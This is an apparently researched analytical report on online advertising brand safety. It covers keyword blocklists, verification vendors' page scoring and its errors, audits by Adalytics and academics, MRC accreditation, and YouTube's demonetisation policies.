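People who want to avoid a word list can often do so. The Markup's *Google Has a Secret Blocklist that Hides YouTube Hate Videos from Advertisers* (2021) tested a list that Google used to stop advertisers from searching for hate videos to advertise on. Google blocked "KKK" but missed dozens of the 86 hateful terms and slogans that the reporters tried. Avoiding a list is harder for a gay newspaper, which can hardly stop using the word "gay", than for an extremist, who can invent a new slogan. Still, Bedir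 Aydemir of News UK, which publishes The Times, told CHEQ that he had heard of smaller publishers changing how they wrote to avoid the blocks.

### What keyword blocking costs publishers

The usual estimate, from CHEQ, is that keyword blocking cost US news publishers $2.8 billion in 2019. CHEQ sells a verification service that competes with keyword tools. It commissioned the study, carried it out with the University of Baltimore's business school, and supplied some of the data.

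The calculation starts with $12 billion of advertising on US news sites. CHEQ took 40% of the ad space to be beside neutral or uncontroversial content, and it found that keyword lists wrongly blocked 57% of such articles. It also reported that only 80% of ads on these sites were subject to keyword lists. Multiplying all of these gives

$$\$12\text{ billion} \times 0.40 \times 0.57 \times 0.80 \approx \$2.2\text{ billion}$$

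Without the 80% step, the calculation gives $2.7 billion, close to the published figure, so CHEQ seems to have left that step out. Its estimates for Britain and Japan also fit the calculation without it.

The inputs are weak as well. The 57% comes from CHEQ's *Brand Safety Blocklist Report*, which covered a single day's news. More than half of the $12 billion was spent on consumer magazines, not newspapers. Above all, the method counts the whole value of a blocked ad as lost, when another advertiser with a shorter list will often buy the space for somewhat less. The publisher loses the full value only when nobody else fills the space, which is more likely if the ad is blocked after the auction. One British newspaper publisher told CHEQ that it sometimes had to refund clients whose ads were blocked. The $2.8 billion is therefore probably too high, though news organisations still quoted it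 in 2026.

A test with Reuters offers firmer evidence of how often keyword lists block safe pages. In 2025, IAS checked Reuters pages that its own software had cleared as low or medium risk against a typical keyword list. The list would have blocked 54% of the news pages, according to AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters' Brand-Safe Stories*. It would have blocked only 4.27% of the lifestyle pages, but those pages had 13.5% of the section's impressions, so page counts can understate the share of impressions blocked. The list would have blocked one lifestyle page, about a film shoot for "The Devil Wears Prada 2", because its web address contained the word "shot".

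IAS ran no ads in the test, and it sells the software used as the benchmark. It also gave a much smaller figure for actual blocking, saying that keywords alone stop just 0.25% of the impressions it handles. Phil Andraos, general manager of Reuters Digital, said advertisers use extensive keyword lists "in the majority of cases".

Both could be right, because the 0.25% covers every kind of site. If news made up 2% of the impressions IAS handles, and all the blocked impressions were on news sites, keywords would block one in eight news impressions. The figure also omits blocks for which a keyword list was only one of the reasons.

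### Keyword lists in 2026

Lists of blocked words have grown. CHEQ reported lists of up to 3,000 words in 2019, and a British publisher recently showed Allan one with 34,000 words in 22 languages. The lists also keep ads off sports coverage, since match reports are full of words like "shoot", "strike" and "attack". Reach, a newspaper group with its own brand safety product, found that blocklists had wrongly kept ads off 45% of its coverage of the Euro 2024 final.

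Even the vendors now criticise keyword blocking. AdExchanger reported that Mark Zagorski, the chief executive of DoubleVerify, has complained about "the dreaded keyword blockers" that his company helped to popularise. IAS says it still offers them because clients want the choice. A publisher told Digiday that a couple of companies had built a huge business on blocking ads and would lose money if they stopped.

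Advertisers are not pressing for change either. In a recent poll by the News Alliance, a group that supports journalism, 42% of advertisers and 47% of agencies said they would not relax their brand safety settings. Digiday's *The 'sperm whale' problem* describes how heavy blocking can leave a campaign short of the impressions it was meant to buy. The HarrisX surveys found that ads do as well beside crime and politics as beside sport, but this seems to have changed few minds.

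Google now offers a simpler way to avoid the news. On 1 October 2026 it replaced the old sensitive categories in Display & Video 360, its DSP, with the three grades of content it uses on YouTube and ten "content themes" (Rijo, 2026, *Google drops DV360 sensitive categories, leaving 3 tiers and 10 themes*). An advertiser can exclude a whole theme, such as news, politics, religion or health (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining content themes*). A single setting is much easier to maintain than a list of 34,000 words, and it won't block a football report for the word "shoot". But an advertiser that excludes news to avoid reports of a war will also be unable to advertise beside the election results or the story about the black hole.

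## Verification vendors: how pages are scored and what tests of the scores found

Verification vendors such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS) sell assessments of individual pages. These can cover pages that are missing from site lists, and they can take account of context that keyword lists ignore, such as whether "shot" refers to gunfire or soccer. Software makes nearly all of the assessments, and outsiders have only occasionally been able to check them.

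### How a page gets its score

The vendor's software visits web pages in advance and collects their text and details such as the title. According to Smith and colleagues, it then uses language-processing models and hand-written rules to give each page a risk level in each of the vendor's categories, such as violence, alcohol or hate speech. The vendor stores the results.

In pre-bid filtering, the demand-side platform (DSP) looks up the page's address in a copy of these scores before deciding whether to bid. The advertiser sets the limits, perhaps accepting low-risk violence but no hate speech.

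If the DSP bids and wins, the vendor can check the page again through post-bid verification. A tag, a piece of the vendor's code wrapped around the ad, runs in the reader's browser as the ad loads. Depending on what the advertiser has bought, the tag either records what surrounds the ad or stops the ad from appearing. The tag can't always identify the page, because publishers often load ads inside several nested frames, and browser security can prevent code in the inner frame from identifying the page outside. Industry guidelines require vendors to report how often they can identify the page from inside these frames, according to PPC Land, a trade news site.

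The vendor then reports a violation rate to the advertiser, which is the share of the advertiser's ads that ran on pages outside its limits. PPC Land gives a rate of 4.6% for North America in 2024. This rate covers everything an advertiser has chosen to avoid, which may include ordinary news, whereas Google's 2017 estimate, thousands of times lower, covered only extremist videos on YouTube.

DoubleVerify's *Statement on Adalytics Report* (2025) explains that one classification system serves both its pre-bid filter and its post-bid measurement. If the software mistakes a racist page for a harmless one before the auction, it will probably count the ad there as safe afterwards. Post-bid measurement can still catch an ad that ran on a different page from the one in the bid request, or on a page whose score has changed. But a violation rate of zero in the vendor's report mainly shows that the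 campaign followed the vendor's scores, not that the scores were right.

### Pages without a score

Vendors don't score every page. DoubleVerify says it classifies a page only after it has carried a certain amount of advertising, because measuring every address on the internet is not feasible. Until then, the page is "unclassified". Advertisers using DoubleVerify's main pre-bid product can choose to block unclassified pages, and the company says most do. Google's DSP offers a similar option for pages that IAS has not rated, according to Rijo.

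Some vendors give an unscored page the rating of the whole site. This works well enough for a cookery magazine, where most pages are alike, but badly for a site where anyone can upload material and pages vary widely. Scores also go out of date, since a page that was harmless when the software scanned it may have a different story or many new comments a week later.

Classifying only pages above a traffic threshold makes commercial sense because most ads run on busy pages, but it leaves out the pages advertisers know least about. On an anonymous image-sharing site, every picture has its own page and few people visit any one of them, so most of the site could remain unclassified even if it had millions of visitors overall. Advertisers can avoid this risk by blocking unclassified pages, but they then lose new articles and small publishers, as they would with an inclusion list.

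### Who pays, and who checks the vendors

Advertisers usually pay for verification by volume. DoubleVerify's revenue rose 9% to $205.6 million in the third quarter of 2026, although its clients paid 2% less per thousand ads measured, according to *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes* (Rijo, 2026). A vendor paid this way earns the same from a correct score as from a wrong one, so it has a reason to be accurate only if clients can find its mistakes and leave.

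Vendors also take money from the publishers whose pages they rate. Adalytics, which sells its own service for tracking ads, cites the vendors' financial filings in its audit *“AI” brand safety technology* (2024). DoubleVerify earned $45.5 million from the selling side in 2023, and IAS earned $15.7 million from publishers in the first quarter of 2024. Publishers have legitimate reasons to buy these tools, such as finding out why advertisers are avoiding an article. The audit contains no evidence that paying publishers got better scores, but the arrangement gives vendors a reason to please publishers as well as advertisers.

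Affiliates of the investment firm Novacap bought IAS for $1.7 billion, according to Law360's *Vista Equity Hit With Stockholder Suit Over $1.7B IAS Sale*. The audience-measurement company Nielsen agreed in August 2026 to buy DoubleVerify at a valuation of $2.15 billion (AdNews, 2026), and afaqs! (2026) reported in early December that the purchase was complete.

The main outside check on vendors is voluntary accreditation by the Media Rating Council (MRC), a US body that audits advertising measurement. The MRC uses two standards. Its 2012 guidelines cover services that classify a site or page by its text and keywords. They don't require vendors to examine images, video or sound, and the word "safety" doesn't appear in them. A 2018 supplement covers services that examine images, video and sound as well as text.

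Many vendors accredited only under the older guidelines advertised "brand safety" anyway. The MRC prohibited this in October 2025, as Ivie, Torrieri and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy for Property-Level Ad Verification Representations*. After a grace period ending on 18 April 2026, the MRC would withdraw accreditation from any vendor that described a text-based service as brand safety. Vendors with text-based services must also disclose that they ignore images and video, how often they revisit pages, what they know about their error rates, and when an unclassified page inherits its site's rating.

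Vendors may still describe the service as "suitability", but suitability usually requires finer distinctions than safety, and a tool that can't detect a pornographic photograph may not be able to make them.

Accreditation also doesn't show whether a particular score is right. The MRC's standards contain no specific definitions or examples of safe and unsafe content, as Smith and colleagues point out, so two accredited vendors can rate the same page differently and both still comply.

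Ivie and colleagues acknowledge that few organisations have sought accreditation under the stricter standard and even fewer have achieved it. GumGum, one of those that achieved it, lost its accreditation in September 2025, according to the Media Rating Council's *MRC Accreditation Updates* (2025). Meta withdrew from the audits and so gave up its brand safety accreditation for the Facebook and Instagram feeds less than four months after receiving it (Daily Research News Online, 2025). TechIntelPro reported that the vendor Zefr had become the first outside company accredited to check individual YouTube videos.

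### Why a good filter mostly blocks good pages

Most of a filter's blocks are mistakes when the content it looks for is rare, even if the filter is very accurate. Suppose advertisers can buy one billion impressions, and 0.01% of them, or 100,000, are on pages no advertiser would want. A filter that catches 99% of the bad impressions and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones would block 99,000 bad impressions and about 10 million good ones.

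| | Bad impressions | Good impressions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 99,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,098,000 |
| Filter allows | 1,000 | 989,901,000 | 989,902,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 999,900,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The filter misses 1,000 bad impressions and blocks about 10 million good ones, so only about 1% of what it blocks is bad. In general, if *b* is the share of impressions that are bad, *s* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of good impressions that it wrongly flags, then

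$$\text{share of blocked impressions that are bad} = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}$$

When *b* is 0.0001, the first term in the denominator is tiny and the second is close to *f*, so catching more of the bad pages hardly changes the result. For half of the blocked impressions to be bad, the filter would have to flag no more than about one good impression in 10,000, a hundredth of the 1% rate assumed here.

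Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a filter. This one classifies about 99% of impressions correctly, but a filter that blocked nothing would classify about 99.99% correctly. IAS has advertised itself as "42% more accurate than the next best provider", but an advertiser can't use that figure in the formula because it doesn't separate bad pages missed from good pages blocked.

The two errors also harm different parties. At $2 per thousand, the 1,000 missed impressions cost advertisers $2, though a newspaper could report on any one of them. The 10 million wrongly blocked impressions are worth about $20,000 to publishers, who may recover much of that by selling the space to other buyers. Advertisers barely notice wrongly blocked pages because they can usually buy space elsewhere. They are also the vendors' main customers, so vendors have more reason to fix a miss that embarrasses a client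 than to stop blocking good pages.

Human reviewers could correct some of the overblocking. If the blocked impressions were on 10,000 pages with about 1,000 each, one person spending a minute on each page could review them all in about 170 hours. If each page had only ten impressions, there would be about a million pages, and reviewing them would take about 17,000 hours. Human review is practical for popular articles but not for the many pages with few visitors. Reviewing blocked pages also wouldn't find the 1,000 bad impressions that the filter allowed.

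These percentages are assumptions, because vendors don't publish the actual figures. The result also depends on how much the advertiser wants to avoid. If that is 1% of all content instead of 0.01%, about half of the same filter's blocks are correct. News articles will also get more of the false alarms than recipes, because they discuss violence, drugs and terrorism far more often.

### Three vendors rate the news

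Smith and colleagues tested how consistently vendors rate news articles. The DSP receives most scores privately, but some publishers also fetch scores when a page loads, to help Google's ad-serving software choose an ad. Those scores pass through the reader's browser, where anyone with the right tool can read them.

The team started with the 250 most popular sites on a list of news domains and found 51 usable English-language sites with visible scores, including four from a publisher that cooperated anonymously. They collected data from 4,352 articles, of which 3,219 had a rating from DoubleVerify, IAS or Oracle. Of the rated articles, 1,416 (43.99%) had an unsafe rating from at least one vendor. The share was 52.14% on general and breaking news sites and 32.67% on sites devoted to a subject such as business or fashion.

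| Vendor | Articles rated | Rated unsafe | Categories considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAS | 1,666 | 53.7% | 29 |
| DoubleVerify | 1,261 | 35.5% | 17 |
| Oracle | 1,053 | 22.2% | 10 |

The vendors rated different sets of articles, so the table alone doesn't prove that IAS is stricter. The 672 articles rated by more than one vendor allow a better comparison. Of the 583 articles rated by two vendors, 22.98% received conflicting ratings on whether they were safe. Of the 89 rated by all three, 41.57% did.

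Some agreement happens by chance. If two vendors each called 80% of articles safe at random, they would still agree 68% of the time. The researchers therefore also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

The agreement score is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 and treat 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Agreement was 0.53 between Oracle and DoubleVerify, 0.42 between Oracle and IAS, and only 0.19 between DoubleVerify and IAS. An older Adalytics study, *Tens of thousands of news articles are labeled as unsafe for advertisers*, found a similar problem with another pair of vendors, Comscore and Moat, which agreed on about 58.7% of Wall Street Journal articles.

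One explanation is that the vendors use different categories. A vendor with a category for natural disasters will flag an article about an earthquake that another vendor ignores, and neither is wrong. Smith's team therefore compared individual categories that at least two vendors shared. In the 369 comparisons where at least one vendor flagged the article, the vendors disagreed 231 times (62.6%). They disagreed on hate speech in 27 of 31 cases. Advertisers are supposed to agree that hate speech is unacceptable, but a news article is more likely to report it than to engage in it, and the vendors may differ in how they treat such reports.

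Other ratings are hard to defend under any definition. IAS rated an article about a Samsung Galaxy phone update high risk for drugs and one about plans for an Arizona highway medium risk for adult content. Oracle labelled a New Yorker article about Black identity as crime. DoubleVerify did not flag an article on the exploding pagers in Lebanon for death and injury, although the article reported nine dead and 2,750 injured.

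IAS's ratings were also inconsistent with each other. It had separate categories for "Adult" and "Sexual Content", and at least one applied to 179 articles. IAS rated 155 of those safe in one category and unsafe in the other. An advertiser that had selected only one of these categories would have received much less protection than it expected, or avoided different articles from those it intended.

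These results suggest that a 1% rate of wrong flags is optimistic for news. If every article had one correct rating, one vendor would be wrong each time two vendors disagreed. A disagreement rate of 23% would then mean that at least 11.5% of their ratings were wrong, and more if they sometimes made the same mistake. Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions, so 11.5% is not a true error rate, but it is far above 1%.

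The study has several limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It has no human ratings to compare the scores with, so it measures disagreement between vendors, not accuracy. It covers only sites whose owners fetch the scores, and those owners may differ from others. All 89 articles with three ratings came from Forbes, so the three-vendor figure of 41.57% is much weaker evidence than the two-vendor figure. One author works for DeepSee, a company that also classifies websites.

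IAS does not normally give an overall verdict, so the researchers counted an article as unsafe if IAS rated its risk above "very low" in any category. An advertiser that tolerates low risk, or cares only about terrorism, would still advertise on many of those articles. The 43.99% is therefore the share of articles that a very cautious advertiser might avoid, not the share that lost their ads.

Professional news is also an easier test in one respect, because editors have already kept out most of the worst material. For user-written content, Smith and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Vargo, Hopp and Agarwal, *Balancing Brand Safety and User Engagement in a Two-Sided Market*. It compared Reddit's own brand safety classifications with scores from Perspective, an automated tool that rates how toxic a comment is. The researchers found signs of misclassification, particularly on busy forums, and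 suggested that potential ad revenue may have influenced Reddit's classifications. Perspective also makes mistakes, including penalising LGBTQ users unfairly, so a mismatch doesn't prove that Reddit was wrong. But Reddit sells the ads on the forums it classifies, which gives it a reason to be lenient with the popular ones.

### Ads on pages that should have been easy to catch

Adalytics looked for the opposite mistake, bad pages that vendors had allowed. Its 2024 audit began when the head of media at a multinational company asked it to review the company's ads. The company's agency, DSP and verification vendor had all said its campaigns were 100% brand safe. The company was paying for pre-bid filtering, keyword blocking and post-bid checks, but Adalytics still found the company's ads on pages with crudely pornographic titles.

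The auditors then examined pages on Fandom, a site where fans write encyclopaedias about games and films. They asked marketers from several large companies which pages they would consider unsafe, and recorded the ads on those pages. An Ikea ad ran on a page whose title called for the lynching of Black people, and a Grammarly ad ran on one that repeated a racial slur 5,861 times.

A vendor's code in an ad is weak evidence that the advertiser bought brand safety protection, since advertisers also use such code to detect bots or check that an ad is visible. But some of the ads also contained encoded billing notes from the DSP. The decoded note in the Ikea ad included a charge for DoubleVerify brand safety, and the one in the Grammarly ad included a charge for the IAS equivalent. These charges are good evidence that the advertisers were buying some kind of protection, though they do not show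 which categories the advertisers had chosen to block.

Fandom's pages requested a rating from IAS before each auction and sent the full address of the page. For a page titled with the same racial slur in decorative lettering, IAS returned "very low" risk in all seven categories, including hate speech. It rated another pornographic page high risk for adult content, so the system was working at least some of the time. The decorative lettering may have hidden the slur from software that reads text, but several pages with titles in plain English were also rated very low risk.

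As Adalytics acknowledges, the audit can't show how often such errors happen, because it chose these pages for looking bad. Some were encyclopaedia articles on subjects such as prostitution and war crimes, which some advertisers might accept. In October 2024, officials from the US Justice Department and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service asked advertisers about both vendors.

A second audit followed in February 2025. While studying ads shown to bots, Adalytics opened an archived page from imgbb.com, an anonymous image-sharing site, and found what appeared to be child sexual abuse material with ads on the same page. It stopped and notified law enforcement. Adalytics' *Are ad tech vendors facilitating or monitoring ads on a website* (2025) notes that the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children had sent the site 27 notices about such material from 2021 to 2023. The Canadian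 Centre for Child Protection confirmed two of the images Adalytics reported and issued takedown notices.

Ads for dozens of large companies, and for the US Department of Homeland Security, had run on the site, many beside legal pornography. Several advertisers told Adalytics that their vendors had marked 100% of the measured impressions there as safe or suitable. The advertisers could not check this, because buying tools such as Amazon's did not show which pages had carried their ads.

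DoubleVerify replied that the site accounted for only 0.000047% of the ads it measured, that most of these had appeared beside neutral content, and that it had blocked tens of thousands of other ads there in the previous 30 days. It had correctly classified some of the pornographic pages, but other pages had too little traffic to receive a score. It also said the audit contained no data explicitly showing a client's ad beside child abuse material.

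Both accounts could be true. DoubleVerify's percentage equals 470 ads per billion, fewer than the 1,000 misses in the worked example, so a vendor could be right about nearly everything and still let these ads through. But the percentage is a poor measure of how well the filter worked on imgbb.com, because it compares the site's ads with all the ads DoubleVerify measured across all sites. A better measure would be the share of ads on the site's explicit pages that the company stopped. DoubleVerify didn't publish that figure, and Adalytics couldn't calculate it from outside.

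The case also shows why the MRC's distinction matters. A page on an image-sharing site may contain one photograph and hardly any words, so text-analysis software has almost nothing to score. Someone who knew what the site was could have blocked all of it. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal made much the same point in a letter to DoubleVerify, which Blackburn's office published. They asked whether the company reviewed the missing children center's annual reports and, if so, why it had continued to let clients' ads run on the site.

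The senators also wrote to IAS, Google, Amazon, the MRC and the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG). According to Marketing Brew's *Legislators ask DoubleVerify, IAS for answers after new report* (2025), Amazon said it regretted the placements and had blocked the sites, Google said it had acted against them the year before, and IAS said it was reviewing the allegations. DoubleVerify blocked the site, began reviewing image-hosting sites more strictly and announced a separate category for file-sharing services that people could abuse.

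### DoubleVerify takes Adalytics to court

DoubleVerify later sued Adalytics over a different report, from March 2025, which said that many large advertisers' ads had been shown to bots despite the vendors' filters. DoubleVerify objected that the report covered only filtering before the bid. It said its systems also remove bot traffic from the bill after an ad has run, so clients would not necessarily have paid for those impressions. It also claimed that at least 62 of the 115 screenshots the report presented as its customers' ads had no apparent connection to DoubleVerify.

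Adalytics answered that DoubleVerify did not dispute the central finding, that bots had received the ads (MediaPost's *Adalytics To Judge*). The MRC sided with DoubleVerify on the method, saying the industry's standard relies on removing bot traffic afterwards.

On 27 April 2026, Theodore Chuang, a federal judge in Maryland, allowed most of the case to proceed, including the defamation and false advertising claims. He dismissed a claim that Adalytics had interfered with DoubleVerify's business, but allowed DoubleVerify to refile it. At this stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't decide whether the report was misleading. According to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules* (2026), to win on false advertising, DoubleVerify must prove that Adalytics published the report to promote its own products.

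Adalytics' commercial interest is central to the case. According to the legal commentary *Despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* (2026), Adalytics had said on its website that it publishes research partly to attract clients. The judge treated that as a reason the report might count as advertising, even though it read more like an analysis.

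The suit doesn't challenge the audits of Fandom and imgbb.com, but it could affect similar work. Few people outside the vendors have the skills to audit their scores, and many of those people work for competitors. If a competitor's research can count as advertising, publishing an audit becomes riskier. That may make auditors more careful about what a tag proves, which would be an improvement, or it may discourage them from publishing at all.

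### AI-written pages and the "premium" grade

In 2026, Rijo's guide to brand safety claimed in a caption that brand safety filters gave AI slop the top grade more than 70% of the time. AI slop refers to pages that software mass-produces, with little or no human input, to earn ad money.

The figure comes from a study that the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), the Association of National Advertisers (ANA) and the technology company Fiducia released on 28 July 2026. According to TAG's *TAG/ANA/Fiducia Analysis Quantifies Level of “AI Slop” in Digital Advertising Supply Chain* (2026), the pages did well on conventional quality metrics, which include whether a person or a bot received the ad, whether the ad was visible on the screen, and whether anyone could measure it. None of these metrics concerns what the page says, so the finding is not evidence that software for detecting hate speech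 or pornography had failed.

It does show that a "premium" grade can mean little. The AI-written pages had less bot traffic than other pages (0.05% against 0.32%) and a higher share of visible ads (77.2% against 74.9%). Quality impressions on them also cost about 15% more, at $7.08 per thousand against $6.15. According to PPC Land, the owners build these pages to load quickly and pass such checks because their income depends on it. The announcement doesn't give the share of ordinary pages graded premium, so the 70% may not be unusually high.

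The study estimated that between 1.3% and 2.4% of ad spending on the open web went to AI slop. The lower figure came from software that examined individual pages, with people checking what it flagged, and the higher one came from classifying whole sites. Advertisers' exposure ranged from 0.11% to 13.84% of their spending. Known publishers had almost none of these pages, so inclusion lists should work well against AI slop.

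About 88% of the AI slop also met the definition of made-for-advertising sites, so tools for avoiding those sites would catch most of it, but the other 12% escaped existing tools. In May 2026 Integral Ad Science (IAS) released a filter for low-quality AI content, at first only for English text on the open web. IAS reports that avoiding such pages cut advertisers' cost per successful result by 24%, but this is a seller's claim about its own product. Advertisers may also object to paying for worthless pages even when those pages don't harm their reputations.

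### AI agents and ads in ChatGPT

Vendors are now connecting their scores more closely to ad buying. In June 2026 DoubleVerify introduced what it calls a cognitive engine, which links its verification data to how campaigns are run. Its chief executive, Mark Zagorski, described it as a "brain" that ties together the company's AI tools, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Makes Brand Safety Agentic, Deploys ‘Cognitive Engine’* (2026). "Agentic" refers to AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step.

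This could shorten the time between finding a bad site and excluding it. At present, someone at the agency often has to read a report and change a setting. But if software acts on the scores directly, a wrong score can change a campaign before anyone has seen it. The vendor would also be reporting on placements its own tools helped choose, making it less independent of the buying than a company that only measures.

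Ads in chatbots pose a different problem because there is no page to score in advance. ChatGPT shows an ad below its answer to a user's question, and the software matches the ad to the conversation partly through hints the advertiser supplies. Each conversation is new and private, so a vendor can't visit it beforehand. A stored score would be useless because nobody else will have quite the same conversation.

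On 5 October 2026 IAS announced a pilot that reports on the safety and suitability of ChatGPT ads for a small group of advertisers. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot*, notes that IAS gave no date for wider access and did not say how many advertisers were taking part. IAS described only reporting and did not mention blocking ads. Outside vendors could also offer only reporting on YouTube in April 2017.

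IAS also did not explain how it judges a placement. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has said it keeps conversations private from advertisers, but a person or software has to examine a conversation to decide whether an ad belongs below it. IAS might run its own code beside the ad, study a sample or rely on data from OpenAI. If OpenAI supplies only a label such as "health" or "violence", IAS's report will give the advertiser OpenAI's own judgment of the conversation rather than an independent one.

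## YouTube's entry thresholds, human reviewers and demonetisation

YouTube can take every ad off a video and refuse to pay the person who uploaded it, whereas a verification vendor can keep only its own clients' ads off a page. When YouTube removes or limits the ads on a video, creators call it demonetisation. The video usually stays online, but its uploader loses some or all of the income from it.

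### From upload to appeal

To earn a share of ad revenue, a creator must join the YouTube Partner Program. *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain* (Dunna, Keith and colleagues, 2022) describes how channels were admitted in 2020. A channel needed a minimum number of subscribers and hours of viewing. YouTube's software and reviewers then checked the channel's theme, its newest and most popular videos, and details such as descriptions and thumbnails.

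Even after a creator joined the YouTube Partner Program, each video had to meet YouTube's advertiser-friendly guidelines to carry ads. These guidelines restrict swearing, violence, sexually suggestive material and sensitive subjects, and are stricter than YouTube's rules on what can stay online. A creator with a good record could run ads on a new video immediately by declaring that it met the guidelines. If a later check found otherwise, YouTube could remove the ads and stop accepting that creator's declarations. Creators could also upload a video as unlisted, which hides it from the public, and wait 20 to 60 minutes for an automated decision.

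At this point nobody at YouTube had watched the video. The software could change its decision several times in the first 48 hours, and viewers' reactions could change it later. The creator saw a dollar sign, green if the widest range of advertisers could buy ads on the video and yellow if it would get limited ads or none. Ads are limited partly because of advertisers' own settings. Companies that choose the strictest of Google's three grades of content won't bid on a video full of swearing, so its creator usually earns less.

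A creator could appeal against demonetisation, and a reviewer would look at the video. The review took from a few hours to several weeks, and YouTube prioritised videos with a lot of traffic. Many videos get most of their views in the first day or two, so a creator who won an appeal after a week got the ads back but not the income from those views.

In November 2020 YouTube began allowing ads on videos whose creators were not earning from them. An extremist channel too small to join the programme still gets no money, which addresses the complaint that advertisers were funding extremists. But ads can now appear on its videos unless YouTube classifies them as unsuitable, so the entry threshold no longer keeps ads off them.

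### The first threshold and the children's videos

In April 2017, soon after Google promised advertisers new safeguards, YouTube stopped running ads on channels with fewer than 10,000 lifetime views. Bardin (2017), who announced the rule for YouTube, said people were copying other creators' videos and earning money from them. Streaming Media's *YouTube Sets Limits on Which Partner Channels Can Show Ads* linked the rule to the boycott. Both motives probably played a part, because Bardin also said 10,000 views would give YouTube enough information to check whether a channel followed its rules.

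A threshold helps reviewers by giving them fewer channels to check and more evidence about each one. It also makes a ban harder to recover from, since the owner has to build a new audience before earning again. But popularity is a poor guide to what a video contains. The Islamic State video in The Times's investigation had 115,000 views, more than eleven times the new minimum.

The next scandal involved some very popular videos. In 2017 parents and journalists found large numbers of cheaply made videos in which characters such as Elsa, Spider-Man and Peppa Pig appeared in violent or sexual situations. Their titles often included phrases like "learn colors" and "nursery rhymes", and some of the videos reached YouTube Kids, the company's app for children. Software that relied on titles and familiar characters could easily mistake the videos for harmless cartoons.

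YouTube had barred ads from such videos in June, even those intended as satire. According to *5 ways we’re toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* (Wright, 2017), YouTube had removed ads from 3 million videos under that policy by late November, and from another 500,000 after tightening it. These figures show how many of these videos had been eligible for ads, but not how many YouTube had yet to find.

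In November 2017, advertisers suspended campaigns after The Times found their ads on videos of scantily clad children. The children had apparently uploaded many of the videos themselves, and hundreds of paedophiles had commented on them. One clip had 6.5 million views. *Brands pull YouTube ads over images of children* (Auchard, 2017) reported that Mars stopped advertising on YouTube and Google worldwide, and that Lidl, Diageo, Mondelez and HP also suspended ads. HP blamed a "content misclassification" by Google.

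The telecoms company BT said it had manually tested Google's brand safety measures 20,000 times. But if one ad in 100,000 ran on a bad video, the rate Google had estimated for the extremist videos, 20,000 random tests would have only about an 18% chance of finding one. BT acknowledged that a small number of ads could still appear beside inappropriate videos or comments.

### Ten thousand people

In December 2017 YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, set a goal of having more than 10,000 people across Google working on content that might break its rules in 2018. Streaming Media's *YouTube Will Grow Video Moderation Team to Over 10,000 in 2018* pointed out that this was the total, although some news reports took it to mean 10,000 new staff. It added that the company had not said how many people already did this work or how many would move from other jobs.

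The 10,000 figure is also a poor guide to how many people were checking where ads ran, because those people were to deal with content that might not belong on Google's services at all. In *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform*, Wojcicki separately promised more ad reviewers and more manual selection of videos for advertising, but gave no figures for either.

Ten thousand people could not have watched everything uploaded to YouTube. Uploads of 400 hours a minute come to about 4 million hours a week, which would take about 100,000 people working 40 hours each to watch once. At an assumed $15 an hour, their wages would cost about $3.1 billion a year. YouTube's ad revenue in 2017 was $8.15 billion, and if it paid 55% of that to creators, it kept about $3.7 billion. The wages would have used up most of that, without counting second reviews or appeals.

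YouTube therefore used people partly to train software. Its staff had reviewed nearly 2 million videos for violent extremism since June, and the software learned from their decisions to find similar videos. Wojcicki said the software had since assessed material that would have taken 180,000 people working full time to assess. It had flagged 98% of the videos YouTube removed for violent extremism. This percentage excludes undetected extremist videos, so it doesn't show how many the system missed. The removals also concern the worst content on the site, whereas the ad guidelines require finer judgments about material that can stay online.

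### Stricter entry and a hand-checked package

In January 2018 YouTube replaced the 10,000-view rule with a requirement of 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the previous 12 months. New channels had to meet it at once, and existing ones had until 20 February. If an average view lasts five minutes, 4,000 hours is 48,000 views within a year, while the old rule required 10,000 over a channel's whole life.

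YouTube (2018) told creators that the higher standard would keep spammers, impersonators and other bad actors from earning money and harming everyone else's income. It said 99% of the affected channels had made less than $100 in the previous year, and 90% had made less than $2.50 in the previous month. It described the number of affected channels only as "significant".

A subscriber minimum could not exclude famous creators. Weeks earlier, Logan Paul, one of YouTube's stars, had posted a video showing the body of a suicide victim. His channel was part of Google Preferred, the package of popular channels for which large advertisers paid extra. YouTube removed it from the package and acknowledged in its message to creators that one large channel could affect how advertisers saw the whole site.

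Google (2018) told advertisers that it would manually review the channels in Google Preferred, its premium package, and show ads only on videos it had verified against its ad guidelines. It expected to finish the reviews in the United States by mid-February and elsewhere by the end of March. Google could not offer human review across the whole site, and advertisers using the ordinary auction still relied mainly on software.

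### The comments that a video filter could miss

On 17 February 2019 Matt Watson, a video blogger, posted a 20-minute video about how paedophiles commented on ordinary YouTube videos of young girls, and how YouTube recommended similar videos to users who clicked on one. His video had more than 1.7 million views by 20 February. Nestlé's American companies, the game maker Epic and the food company Dr. Oetker suspended their YouTube advertising, and people familiar with the matter said Disney had too (Bergen, De Vynck and Palmeri, 2019, *Disney, Epic Games Pull YouTube Ads After Blogger Makes ‘Pedophilia Ring’ Claim*). AT&T, which had returned to YouTube a month earlier after a 22-month absence, also left.

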